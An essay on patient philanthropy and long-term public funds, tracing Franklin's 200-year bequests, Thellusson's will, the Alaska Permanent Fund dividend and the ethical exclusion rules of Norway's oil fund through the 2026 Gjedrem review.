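The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known recent case for waiting, which he calls patient philanthropy. He recommended that some donors invest their money so that later generations can spend a larger sum with better information, in the interview *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). He recognized that a fund could be lost or its managers' values could change, but thought the likely benefits outweighed those risks.

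Part of the argument for saving now and spending later is that many people are impatient. They would rather have a benefit now than later simply because it comes sooner, and they will pay interest to get it. A donor who cares equally about people in every century can collect that interest by lending to impatient people. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, adds that donors respond to one another. Suppose a patient donor and an impatient one both want to support a clinic. In the simplest version of his model, only the impatient donor spends at first, and only the patient donor spends later. The impatient donor has an advantage, because she can spend everything early and rely on the patient donor to keep the clinic open.

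Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion directly to poor people, who invest it in a stock index fund at 7 percent a year. A century later it would be worth about $8.7 trillion. If waiting were so valuable to them, they could invest the money themselves. Most would presumably buy food or repair a roof instead, which suggests they need the money now.

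The recipients are choosing for themselves and perhaps their children, while the donor also cares about strangers born in 2100, which can be a reason to wait. But those strangers will probably be richer than the people who went without, so a donor who waits must believe that the larger sum more than makes up for the strangers' smaller need.

The case for saving now and spending later is weaker for urgent dangers. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing the risk of human extinction changes over time. If the danger is greatest in the next few decades, a fund that matures in 2126 will be too late to help.

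### Thellusson's will and the limits on saving

Governments have sometimes stopped founders from delaying spending for too long. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his fortune, well over half a million pounds, to trustees who were to reinvest all the income until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. The money would then go to the senior male descendants of his three sons. His family contested the will, but the courts upheld it because the wait was no longer than the rule against perpetuities allowed.

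People feared that Thellusson's fund would grow into a private fortune of dangerous size, and in 1800 Parliament restricted such arrangements. In most cases, later founders could require trustees to save income only during the founder's life or for 21 years after his death. The act did not apply to Thellusson's will, which ran until the last of the named people died in 1856. At 4 percent a year, the money would have grown tenfold by then. But lawsuits and poor management consumed much of the expected growth, and the heirs received far less than people had feared.

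The Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 abolished the limit on how long most new private trusts in England and Wales can save income, but kept one for charities. A charity's founder can generally require or allow its trustees to save income for up to 21 years, although a court or the Charity Commission can set a longer period. The limit does not cover increases in the value of a charity's investments, so a fund that holds shares with rising prices and small dividends can keep growing.

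American law on saving is looser than British law. Hansmann explains that most states let a charity save only as much income as is reasonable for its purposes, but he found no case in which anyone had used this rule against a university's endowment. Benjamin Franklin could leave money to Boston and Philadelphia to grow for 200 years, while Britain's National Fund needed a special law before it could start saving.

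## Choosing the use later: Franklin's bequests and the Alaska Permanent Fund

Benjamin Franklin and the voters of Alaska both set money aside and left its final use for others to decide later. When Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with instructions that covered only the next 200 years. In 1976, Alaskans voted to save part of the state's oil income without deciding what to do with the earnings.

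### Franklin's 200-year plan

Franklin was president of Pennsylvania in the late 1780s. He decided to give his salary away because he believed that public offices in a democracy should not be profitable. His will of 1788 put £2,000 of it toward making the Schuylkill River navigable. A year later, he concluded that such a sum would do little for a river and changed the will to help young craftsmen instead. Franklin explained in *Franklin's Will* that two friends had once lent him the money to set up as a printer.

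Each city was to lend its £1,000 at 5 percent interest to married craftsmen under 25 who had served an apprenticeship there. Loans would normally be between £15 and £60. A borrower needed two respectable citizens to guarantee his loan, and he had to repay a tenth of it each year. A printer who borrowed £60 would therefore pay £9 in the first year, £6 of the loan and £3 of interest. The managers would lend his repayments to the next applicant. In Boston, the managers were the town's elected officers, called selectmen, and the ministers of three churches. Franklin expected them to work for free.

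At 5 percent a year, £1,000 grows in a century to 1,000 × 1.05^100, or about £131,500. Franklin put it at £131,000. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for a second century. That would grow to £4,061,000 (31,000 × 131), of which the city's inhabitants would receive £1,061,000 and the state government £3 million. Franklin did not say how either should use its share, "not presuming to carry my views farther".

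Franklin gave less specific instructions for uses further in the future. He specified the age and marital status of the first borrowers. For the public works a century later, he suggested projects, such as piping water into Philadelphia from a nearby creek, but let the managers decide.

### Why the funds fell short

In April 1990, *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (Butterfield, 1990) valued the two funds at $6.5 million together. Billy Penn (2023) puts Boston's at about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's at about $2 million. *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990) gives only $520,000 for Philadelphia, but that was probably the city's share without the state's. Franklin had forecast a total of $36 million, according to *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995), so the funds reached less than a fifth of what he expected.

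In 1837, a committee of Philadelphia's council found that 109 of the 112 people with loans from the fund had broken its terms. Nineteen had never paid anything, including some who had borrowed 34 years earlier. The city had waited so long to collect that it could perhaps no longer sue over 58 of the loans. Even if the city had recovered every debt, the fund would have held only $23,627, compared with the $39,833 that compound interest would have produced.

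In Boston, guarantors had to repay all or part of at least 50 of the 91 loans made between 1811 and 1836, and young men found it harder to get anyone to sign for them. William Minot, the fund's treasurer, reported in 1836 that the fund was making no more than about one loan a year. He thought such loans no longer suited young married craftsmen. According to the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960), the managers kept most of the money with a life insurance company from 1827 and made no loans to craftsmen after 1886. Minot put the insurer's return at about 5⅓ percent a year.

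Boston's fund probably outgrew Philadelphia's partly because its managers largely gave up on Franklin's method of lending out the money. Yenawine criticizes the managers in both cities for failing to keep the money on loan, because Franklin wanted to help hardworking people become independent. But Franklin also wanted to leave large gifts to later generations, and once few suitable borrowers applied, the managers could not pursue both aims with the same money.

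Small differences in return also matter a great deal over a century. At 4 percent instead of 5, £1,000 grows to only about £50,500. Boston had about $102,000 left after paying out the first century's money in 1894, and this grew by roughly 4 percent a year to $4.6 million in the early 1990s.

### Who chose Franklin's final uses

Boston was supposed to spend the first century's money in 1891, but a lawsuit by Franklin's heirs delayed it. There was then a dispute over who had the right to decide how to spend it. Franklin had left the choice of public works open, but he had not said who would choose if the town changed its form of government. Boston no longer had selectmen, and its aldermen claimed to have inherited their role. According to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, a court rejected this claim in 1903 and appointed new managers the following year. In 1905, the managers voted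 to create a technical school, and the industrialist Andrew Carnegie matched the money. The school opened in 1908, 17 years after the money was due to be spent.

By the 1950s, the school wanted the rest of the fund. In 1958, the Massachusetts legislature passed a law to end the trust early and give the school the money. A state commission had argued that the school badly needed income and that the country needed technicians to compete with the Soviet Union after Sputnik. The law required the approval of the state's highest court, which refused to give it in 1960. The judges agreed that nobody could make Franklin's loans any more, but they said he had also meant to make a gift to the city and state after 200 years.

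In 1977, legislators considered a bill to commit the money to Boston University when the 200-year term ended. The court advised that this too would be unlawful, because Franklin's will called for "purposes chosen in 1991" and left the choice to the officials of that year.

The school tried again when the trust expired, arguing that the 1958 law should now take effect. In *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts disagreed and left the decision to the city and the state. Nealon (1993) reported that both had appointed commissions to decide how to spend the money, and that the school's president called the ruling a blow. But an instructor at Appalachian State University who later spoke to the school noted on a copy of the article that the legislature had passed another law giving the school the money, and that the governor had signed it.

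Philadelphia's money from the bequest's first century had helped create the Franklin Institute, a science museum that opened in 1934. In 1990, people proposed spending the rest on government deficits, low-income housing, a university, or scholarships for students learning a trade, according to Stewart's *The Philadelphia Bequest*. After some debate, the museum and several community foundations shared the money. The museum received $850,000, which its *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story* says went toward a building campaign that included an IMAX theater.

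In both cities, an institution that Franklin's first gift had helped create received some of the second. This may have been sensible, since Boston's school taught practical skills to about 300 students, most of them poor, which is close to what Franklin had in mind. But the school also had a president and lawyers and had been asking for the money for more than 30 years, while young people who might have wanted a loan to open a shop had no comparable advocates.

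### How Alaska spent $900 million

In 1969, Alaska auctioned oil leases at Prudhoe Bay and took in $900 million in a day, several times the state's annual budget. Politicians on the right wanted to spend the money on construction and loans, while those on the left preferred education and health. Charles Wohlforth recalls in the Anchorage Daily News piece *The Permanent Fund's defined purpose isn't what you think* that both sides got their way. The politicians expected a pipeline to bring in more oil money by 1973, but it took several years longer to build, and the $900 million was gone by the middle of the decade.

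It isn't clear that politicians wasted the windfall. Cliff Groh, a lawyer who later worked on the dividend law, says in KTOO's *Alaska, Inc* that the money paid for services, especially education, in a state that was then new and poor. Some of it went to local governments, which helped lower taxes but produced no new buildings for voters to see. Still, many Alaskans believed that politicians had squandered the money, and that belief strengthened the case for saving the next windfall.

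In 1975, the legislature passed a bill to save half of any future lease payments. Governor Jay Hammond vetoed it because any later legislature could have spent the savings. He wanted to put the fund in the state constitution, so that nobody could spend its principal without another statewide vote.

### A majority without a purpose

The state House debated the constitutional amendment in March 1976, before any oil had flowed through the pipeline. Clark Gruening, a Democratic member, argued that the best time to save money was before it arrived. Cole recounts in *Republican legislators wanted to ban stock market investments by the Permanent Fund* that only one member voted against the plan, fearing that the pipeline would be late and the state would run short of cash.

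House Republicans wanted the constitution to ban investment in stocks, because the state had recently lost $5.6 million of the $18 million it had put into them. The majority left that decision to later legislators, who allowed the fund to buy stocks from 1983. Cole thinks the fund would never have reached its present size under a ban. Legislators in 1976 had just lived through the worst stock market since the Great Depression, so this was a good question to leave open.

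The House also wanted to save all future taxes on oil production. The Senate took the taxes out of the amendment, leaving at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and lease payments to be saved, and passed it 18 to 1. The one opponent, Terry Miller, worried that later politicians would lock away money the state needed. In November 1976, voters approved the amendment by 75,588 to 38,518.

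The amendment gave no purpose for the fund's income, so supporters imagined their own. Bob Atwood, a newspaper publisher, expected the fund to invest in a bridge and a new state capital. Jamie Love, an activist, thought it could invest in day care centers, and business owners hoped for loans. Hammond wanted to pay cash to residents, an idea that dated from his time as a local mayor in the 1960s. The idea was unpopular, so he kept quiet about it. Six days before the vote, he wrote that he could think of "900 million" more reasons to support the fund.

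Elmer Rasmuson, the first chair of the fund's trustees, said the fund had a "negative purpose", which was to stop the state from spending the money now. A supporter of the bridge and a supporter of day care could both vote for that, even if each thought the other's project was a waste. It also helped that the state had not yet received the money, so nobody had to give up a school or a road to pay for the fund.

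The disadvantage was that the vote showed only that Alaskans wanted to save. The people who would have to choose a use had no guidance from the vote, and they could not say that voters had approved their choice.

### Investment fund or development bank

The state made its first deposit, of $734,000, in February 1977, and a four-year argument over how to run the fund began. Cole explains in *The Permanent Fund at 50* that the House favored an investment fund and the Senate favored a development bank for Alaska's economy. But some leading House members also wanted the fund to help the local economy. Hugh Malone, perhaps the fund's main architect in the legislature, wanted it to support Alaskan farming, timber and fishing.

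Oil prices rose by 250 percent between 1978 and 1980, as a revolution overthrew the government of Iran. The state now had enough money to offer loans and grants through other agencies, so legislators could keep the fund out of local lending without disappointing hopeful borrowers. In 1980, they created the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, with a six-member board, to manage the investments. They also added $900 million to the fund, as much as the state had earned from the 1969 auction.

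The legislators had debated this choice for years, and it has worked well financially. But they might have chosen differently if oil had stayed cheap and the fund had been the only money available for development.

### The first dividend

The 1980 legislature also approved Hammond's plan to pay an annual dividend. He thought Alaskans owned the oil and should receive a share of the proceeds directly. He also feared that money spent through government programs would go to the well-connected, while a check would reach everyone, including people in remote villages.

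His original plan gave larger payments to people who had lived in Alaska longer. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court struck it down for treating residents differently on that basis. Groh, then a 27-year-old legislative aide, helped design a replacement that paid everyone the same amount. The first checks, for $1,000, went out that year. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Historical Timeline of the Fund and APFC*, the legislature paid for them with surplus oil revenue, not the fund's own income. Persily (2026), in *Permanent Fund Has Been Permanent for 50 Years*, describes $1,000 as an arbitrary round number. From 1983, a formula in state law set the amount, and the dividend took about half of the fund's yearly earnings.

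### A considered choice or Hammond's plan

The choice of a dividend seems to have been less carefully considered than the choice of an investment fund. Hammond had settled on it before the fund existed, avoided mentioning it when people voted, and then used much of his political influence as governor to get it passed. Wohlforth says the dividend remained unpopular until the first checks arrived. The legislature approved it at the height of an oil boom, in the same year that it abolished the state income tax, so few people had to think about what else the money might have paid for.

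But Hammond needed a majority in the legislature to pass the plan, and the constitution allowed any later majority to spend the income on something else. The courts also forced him to accept equal payments. If legislators had disliked the results, they could have stopped the payments after a year or two more easily than they could have abandoned a half-built bridge.

A yearly payment is harder to stop once people have received it. Nearly everyone in Alaska was expecting a dividend by 1983, whereas nobody had been in 1976. Hammond had the advantage of acting first, and making the choice created support for it. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with Boston's technical school.

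### Guarding the fund or guarding the check

Hammond later wrote that he had hoped the dividend would create a "militant ring of dividend recipients" who would stop politicians from raiding the fund. In 1999, the governor asked voters whether the state should use some of the fund's earnings to balance its budget, after paying dividends and protecting the fund from inflation. Eighty-three percent voted no, although the legislature did not need their approval to spend the earnings this way.

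On the favorable reading, this was the protection Hammond intended. In *The Opportunity Costs of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend*, Marks (2017) mostly criticizes the dividend but accepts that it protected the fund from frivolous uses. He contrasts Alaska's fund with one in the Canadian province of Alberta that paid for local development, infrastructure and loans and did not grow for many years. Marks also cites a study which found that the dividend reduced Alaska's poverty rate from 11 to 9 percent.

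On the less favorable reading, voters were protecting their checks, and a fund that could have served many purposes came to be used almost entirely for dividends. As of 2017, the state had spent almost none of the earnings on anything except dividends and inflation protection. The dividend protected the fund when oil prices fell in 2014, but the state covered its deficits from a separate reserve instead and had nearly emptied it by 2017.

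Marks calculates that Alaska had paid out about $21 billion in dividends by 2016. If the fund had kept and invested the money, it would have held about $135 billion in 2017 instead of $55 billion. Norway's oil fund was worth about twice as much per person at the time and had avoided the usual problems without paying a dividend. Marks adds that Alaska's constitution protected the principal whether or not the state paid a dividend.

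The $80 billion difference probably overstates the cost. It is accurate only if politicians would have left the money unspent for 35 years without a dividend, and Hammond proposed the dividend because he expected them to spend it. The comparison with Norway has a similar weakness. Norway kept its income and sales taxes when the oil money arrived, so its government had less need to draw on the fund. Alaska had abolished its income tax, and without the dividend its legislature might have started spending the fund's earnings much sooner.

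The 1999 vote doesn't show whether people cared about the fund or about their checks, because they would have voted the same way in either case. A better test is a decision that hurts the fund without changing the dividend. The legislature is supposed to move some of the fund's earnings into the principal each year to make up for inflation. It made no transfer for the 2026 fiscal year, although about $1.6 billion was needed, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026). Skipping the transfer does not reduce anyone's next check, so dividend recipients have little immediate reason to object.

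### The veto and the payout rule

In 2016, with the state running large deficits, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money for the dividend, cutting the dividend to $1,022. His opponents tried to remove him from office, and others sued, arguing that he had no power to make the cut. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled on the dispute in 2017, and since then the legislature has set the dividend each year in the budget. The old formula is still in state law, but legislators do not have to follow it.

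In 2018, the legislature adopted a payout rule that for the first time used the fund's earnings to pay for government services as well as dividends. Each year, the state could draw 5.25 percent of the fund's average market value over the first five of the previous six fiscal years. The rate fell to 5 percent from fiscal year 2022. At that rate, the state could draw $4 billion if the fund averaged $80 billion. Averaging makes the draw steadier from year to year, as it does under many university payout rules.

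The rule limits the total draw but does not set how much goes to dividends and how much to public services. Before 2018, the two were mostly funded from separate sources, so a legislator could support both. Now every dollar of the draw that goes to dividends leaves a dollar less for schools or roads, unless the state raises taxes. Alaskans are therefore having much of the argument about the fund's use that they put off in 1976, and hundreds of thousands of them are now used to receiving a check.

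### The dispute in 2026

The fund held $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026. It sent the state $3.8 billion that fiscal year, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators could spend as they wished. According to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), the legislature set the 2026 dividend at $1,000 and added $200 for energy costs. Without the energy payment, the dividend comes to about $600 million, roughly a sixth of what the fund sent the state. The dividend therefore no longer dominates the fund's spending, though the fund is best known for it. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, mentions the dividend when discussing a proposed national fund of AI company shares.

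In June 2026, Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 per person (Stone 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). The payment would cost about $6 billion at the current number of recipients. It would compensate current recipients, but not people born or arriving later, who would otherwise have received the dividend too.

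Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who won the election, wants to change the constitution's rules for the fund. The constitution now protects the principal, but a majority of the legislature can spend the accumulated earnings, which the state keeps in a separate account. One proposal would protect the whole fund by merging the earnings with the principal. In 2021, a group of legislators that Kreiss-Tomkins helped to lead recommended this, but only together with a constitutional guarantee for the dividend and a new limit on state spending.

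Brad Keithley, who campaigns for the dividend, opposes a merger unless the constitution also reserves half of each year's draw for dividends and ties state spending to the size of the private economy. Keithley (2026) argues in *The fiscal amendment* that a merger alone would let the state keep drawing money after years of poor earnings, even if this meant spending what is now protected principal. By his figures, half the draw would be about 29 percent less than the old formula would pay between 2028 and 2036. This implies that the formula would take about 70 percent of the draw, which helps explain why legislators have stopped following it.

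A guaranteed half would still be several times what residents received in 2026, so the legislature would have to cut services or find other revenue. Kreiss-Tomkins has said he would consider a guarantee as part of a wider compromise that also raises new revenue. If voters adopted a guarantee, they would settle part of the question the 1976 amendment left open. A later generation that preferred to spend the money on schools would have to amend the constitution again, with the votes of people who receive the checks.

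## Ethical limits on earning the money: Norway's fund

Norway has also saved its oil income without deciding what to spend it on. Unlike Alaskans, who argue about who should get the money, Norwegians have argued for more than 20 years about how their fund earns it. The Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the Oil Fund, owns shares in thousands of foreign companies. If one of them makes cluster bombs or uses forced labor, Norway takes a share of the profit, whatever it later does with the money.

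### Who owns the fund

Norway set up the fund in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the part of Norway's central bank that runs the fund, writes in *The fund's first 30 years* that the fund's purpose has since grown from shielding the economy against swings in the oil price to saving for later generations. Norway's fund is now the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. Tollersrud (2026), in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, put its value at more than 22 trillion kroner. A year earlier it held 21 trillion kroner, which the pensions magazine IPE converted to €1.8 trillion.

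By law, the savings should help pay for state pensions and benefit both current and future generations. In practice, parliament can spend the money on hospitals, roads or anything else in the budget, because each year's withdrawal fills the gap between government spending and revenue from sources other than oil. Norway's payout rule guides only the size of the withdrawal. The Norwegian government's *Executive summary* of its 2026 report on the fund estimates that withdrawals will pay for about 27 percent of that year's budget.

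NBIM's *Statens pensjonsfond utland Årsrapport 2025* names the Norwegian people as the fund's owners, represented by the government and parliament. But according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance, the central bank, Norges Bank, is the formal owner of the shares and bonds. The ministry has an account at the bank whose balance always equals the market value of those investments, so the state takes the gains and losses. Norges Bank's position is rather like Ben's, since it owns the assets in its own name but cannot keep them for itself.

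Parliament passes the laws that govern the fund and approves major changes. The Norwegian government's *Government Pension Fund Act* puts the Ministry of Finance in charge and sets the objective of earning the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk. The ministry gives Norges Bank a benchmark, a model portfolio of 70 percent shares and 30 percent bonds based on broad global indexes. The bank may depart from it only slightly, so it owns a small piece of almost every large listed company. *Vedlegg II til kongelig resolusjon 7. november 2025* (2025), the government's mandate for a recent review of the fund's ethics, puts the fund's average stake at 1.5 percent across nearly 8,500 companies. Ministers set the strategy but stay out of decisions about individual companies.

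### Shared norms and two duties

In autumn 2002, the government appointed a committee under Professor Hans Petter Graver to propose ethical guidelines for the fund. The committee reported in June 2003. Parliament endorsed guidelines based on the committee's proposal, and they took effect on December 1, 2004, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Graver Committee and Ethical Guidelines* (2007).

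The committee had to write rules on behalf of future generations, who cannot choose the fund's manager and whose moral views nobody can predict. Living Norwegians also disagree about ethics. In the Norwegian government's *The Petroleum Fund*, an English version of its proposals, the committee therefore looked for an "overlapping consensus", meaning norms that people accept for different reasons. A Christian may oppose stealing out of religious duty, and a utilitarian because a society of thieves would be less happy. They can agree on a rule against theft without settling who is right about ethics.

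The committee drew such norms from international standards with wide support, including the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and the UN Global Compact, a set of principles for businesses on human rights, labor and the environment. It rejected Norwegian government policy as a source because policy is full of compromises that change over time, and some of it serves Norway's own interests.

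The committee concluded that Norway had two main duties in running the fund. It should earn a good return over the long term, because the oil will run out and it would be unfair for the few generations who extract it to consume all the proceeds. It should also respect the basic rights of people everywhere by not contributing to serious abuses. The committee thought people exaggerated how often these duties conflict. For example, a fund that owns a bit of everything can lose money when one company's pollution harms another. The committee set aside any duty to relieve global poverty, because that concerned how Norway spends its oil income, not how it invests what it saves.

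It was harder to explain how a shareholder contributes to a company's wrongdoing. A fund usually buys shares from another investor, so the company receives no money and would probably behave the same way without the fund. The committee replied that a person who holds the door open for a bank robber is an accomplice, even if the robber could have got out without help. The fund freely chooses a lasting connection with a company in order to profit from it, so if the company is likely to do something grossly unethical, owning its shares may amount to complicity. The robber's children are not accomplices, although the stolen money pays for their upbringing. On this view, Norwegians born in 2080 will do nothing wrong by spending the fund's money, and the responsibility falls on the people who choose the investments now.

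The committee wanted the fund to exclude a company only to avoid contributing to future wrongs, not to punish it for past ones, so the fund had to judge whether the abuses were likely to continue. To change a company's behavior, the committee recommended engagement, which means voting at shareholder meetings and talking to managers. It did not expect selling shares to have that effect. The fund would automatically exclude makers of certain weapons, and would exclude other companies case by case if owning them carried an unacceptable risk of complicity.

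### Where the consensus ran out

Shared norms settled the easy cases. Norway had signed treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, so hardly anyone would defend owning companies that made these weapons. No treaty clearly banned cluster bombs in 2003, but parliament opposed them and Norway's forces had stopped using them.

The committee disagreed about whether the fund should exclude tobacco producers. Tobacco does enormous harm, and governments had just negotiated an international convention to control it, but it is also a legal product that many people choose to buy. The committee set out the arguments and made no recommendation. The ministry later added tobacco producers to the list of excluded companies.

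The committee also considered excluding all makers of military weapons but decided that too few Norwegians would support this, so the fund went on buying shares in these companies. Requiring broad agreement before excluding anything favors the side that wants to invest, because the fund keeps investing whenever the two sides cannot agree.

The committee believed it had found a consensus on nuclear weapons. It pointed to Norway's decades of support for disarmament and recommended excluding companies that made key components. Yet Norway also belonged to NATO, which relies on nuclear weapons to deter attack. The committee did not want its rule to cover F-16 fighter jets, although they are designed to carry nuclear weapons, because Norway had bought them for other reasons. It also thought that private companies had probably stopped making key components, so its weapons rules would affect very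 few companies, which may have made them easier to agree on.

The committee conceded that even a rule against killing would need exceptions to win general support. Most people would reject complicity in killing unless there were strong reasons for it, but they disagreed about which reasons were strong enough, as the debate over the Iraq war had just shown. Shared norms could provide a starting point, but because of such disagreements the committee wanted elected politicians to approve the final list of excluded products.

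### How the fund excluded a company

Suppose the fund owned shares in a cigarette maker and in a clothing company that mistreated its workers. Under the rules that applied until 2025, the cigarette maker would be excluded almost automatically once the fund's advisers had confirmed what it made, because tobacco was on the list of excluded products.

The clothing company's case would have taken much longer. It would have gone first to the Council on Ethics, an independent body of five members with its own secretariat. The Council monitored the fund's holdings through news stories, databases and reports from campaign groups. Its report *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* explains that it often hired consultants to investigate factories and plantations, because local media seldom report poor working conditions where most people accept them. The consultants usually examined several companies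 in the same industry or country, so that the Council could compare them.

Suppose they found that the company's migrant workers had paid high recruitment fees and would lose their residence permits if they quit. The Council would have asked the company for a response and for evidence that its written policies worked in practice, such as whistleblower reports. If the abuses were isolated, or the company was stopping them, the case would probably have ended there. Otherwise, the Council would have sent the company a draft recommendation for comment, then advised Norges Bank to exclude the company or to place it under observation, usually for four years.

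The bank first had to consider whether engaging with the company might work better. If it decided to exclude the company, the fund sold its shares and the company dropped out of the benchmark. The public could read both the bank's decision and the Council's recommendation, and many other investors followed them. Every year, the Council checked whether the reasons for each exclusion still applied and, if they did not, recommended letting the company back in.

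Until 2015, the Ministry of Finance made the final decision. The Graver committee had wanted this because it considered avoiding unethical investments the owner's job, not the manager's. According to NBIM's *The history*, the Council then began sending its recommendations straight to Norges Bank, whose executive board took over the decisions. This distanced politicians from decisions about individual companies, which is useful when a foreign government complains, but it also gave those decisions to an institution whose main task is to earn a high return.

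The bank still followed most of the Council's advice. From 2015 to 2025, it excluded 88 companies on the Council's recommendation and placed 23 under observation. In 17 cases, it took milder action than the Council had advised, observing seven companies and engaging with the other ten. It also readmitted 20 companies. The Council assessed more than 1,000 cases in those years, so most did not end in exclusion.

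Politicians added new grounds for exclusion over time. A coal rule introduced in 2016 covered mining and power companies that depended on coal for 30 percent or more of their business, and Norges Bank could apply it without waiting for the Council. By the end of 2025, the coal rule accounted for 65 exclusions. In 2021, the ministry added a rule for companies that sell weapons to states that use them in serious and systematic violation of the laws of war. It also extended the nuclear rule to equipment that carries nuclear weapons, such as submarines.

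In November 2025 the fund was excluding 180 companies, a small number compared with the 8,500 it owned shares in. But the number of exclusions is a poor measure of their financial cost, since excluding one giant company can matter more than excluding a hundred small ones. In its mandate for the review, the government gave no estimate of how exclusions had affected returns so far. It asked the reviewers to examine how excluding many large companies would affect the fund's risk and return.

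### Gaza and the technology companies

In the summer of 2025, the war in Gaza made the fund's Israeli investments a political issue. European Pensions' *Norway urges GPFG to review Israeli investments* (2025) reported that on August 5 the Ministry of Finance gave Norges Bank about two weeks to assess them. The ministry mentioned concern about one holding, the Israeli company Bet Shemesh Engines. The fund hurriedly sold several holdings. It also excluded Caterpillar, an American company whose construction machinery the Israeli military used, and the US State Department objected.

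Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, thought much larger exclusions might follow. In a speech on October 23, he pointed out that a UN expert's report on the occupied Palestinian territories had named Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, and that the Council was already investigating several technology companies. IPE reported that the fund's six largest shareholdings were all in big technology companies, which made up about 10 percent of its value. Stoltenberg argued that a fund that could not own the world's largest companies could hardly remain a global index fund.

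Nobody could know how much Norway would lose or gain by selling these shares. If the companies in the 10 percent later returned 3 percentage points a year more than the rest of the fund, selling their shares would lower the fund's annual return by 0.3 points, or about 66 billion kroner on a fund of 22 trillion. If they returned 3 points less, Norway would gain the same amount. A more predictable effect is that the fund would spread its risk less widely.

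The fund also risked angering the United States, where it has more than half of its investments. Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* reported concern about retaliation and quoted Ida Wolden Bache, the central bank's governor, who warned that some practices might strengthen confidence in the fund at home while weakening its position abroad.

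On November 4, 2025, parliament voted to suspend the system. In the decision, reproduced in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Midlertidige endringer av det etiske rammeverket mv. for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2025), parliament asked the government to keep the fund broad and global and to review its ethical rules. Until new rules were ready, the Council would stop recommending exclusions and the bank would stop deciding on them. Parliament also wanted faster reactions when a war or another sudden change altered the conditions for investing in a country. It voted without the usual committee stage, according to ICAN Norge's *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by campaigners against nuclear weapons.

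### The interim guidelines

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance issued temporary rules on November 7, three days after the vote. Its *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) keep all the old criteria, so the Council still looks for companies that make tobacco or violate human rights, but it now only informs Norges Bank about them. The bank can talk to a company, vote at its meetings or sell its shares under the ordinary investment mandate, which requires a financial reason for selling. The ministry also expects the bank to sell if an investment might put Norway in breach of international law, although it considers that risk low.

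Before the suspension, the Council published its recommendations. Under the interim rules, its assessments of new companies stay secret, although it still publishes its advice to readmit excluded ones. Companies can therefore leave the exclusion list, but no new ones can be added. People who had heard in October 2025 that the Council was investigating technology companies had no way to find out what it concluded.

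In March 2026, a UN working group on business and human rights objected that removing the option to exclude companies was incompatible with the UN's guiding principles, according to *Etisk forvaltning av oljefondet* (2026), a report for LO, Norway's largest trade union confederation. In his reply, published by the Norwegian Ministry of Finance as *UN Working Group on the issue of human rights and transnational corporations* (2026), Stoltenberg stressed the fund's financial objective and parliament's request for a review.

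### What the Gjedrem committee proposed

The government gave the review to a nine-member committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of the central bank. The committee delivered its report, NOU 2026:11 (in English, "Responsible Financial Management"), on October 15, 2026, according to the Norwegian government's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026).

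The committee kept Graver's two duties but proposed a different way to balance them. According to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an article from the business school where one member teaches, Norges Bank would normally try engaging with a company first and exclude it only if that failed. The Council would remain independent and still assess the risk of serious abuses, but it would no longer recommend what to do about them. The committee also wanted the bank to plan and rehearse its response to wars, so that it could act faster than it had over Gaza.

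NHH adds that the public should still learn which companies the fund excludes and why, but Tollersrud reports that the Council's advice to the bank would not be published. If both are right, Norwegians would hear about each exclusion but not about cases in which the Council warned of a serious risk and the bank kept the shares. Under the old system they could read about those cases too, including the 17 in which the bank chose a milder response.

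The most disputed proposal would let the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons if they are based in the United States, Britain or France, the three countries that are both allied with Norway and recognized as nuclear powers under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The fund would continue to exclude other companies that make these weapons. It could then buy shares in Lockheed Martin and in BAE Systems, the British company from which Norway is buying frigates.

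The committee reasoned that the world has become more dangerous and that Norway depends on its allies' nuclear weapons for protection. Gjedrem concluded that producing such weapons is ethical if it complies with the treaty, according to ICAN's *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers*. Stoltenberg called it a paradox that Norway belongs to NATO while its fund may not invest in the companies that make NATO's deterrent credible.

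### The objections

Left-wing parties and many campaign groups condemned the report on the day it appeared. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) quotes a Green politician who called the nuclear proposal "completely crazy", and the leader of the governing Labour Party's youth wing also opposed it. Raymond Johansen, a former Labour state secretary who now runs the aid group Norwegian People's Aid, said anyone who saw nuclear weapons as an investment opportunity had not understood their danger. The Red Cross called the proposal a life-threatening signal, according to *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (Teknisk Ukeblad, 2026). The right-wing Progress Party welcomed it and said the fund should not be an instrument of foreign policy.

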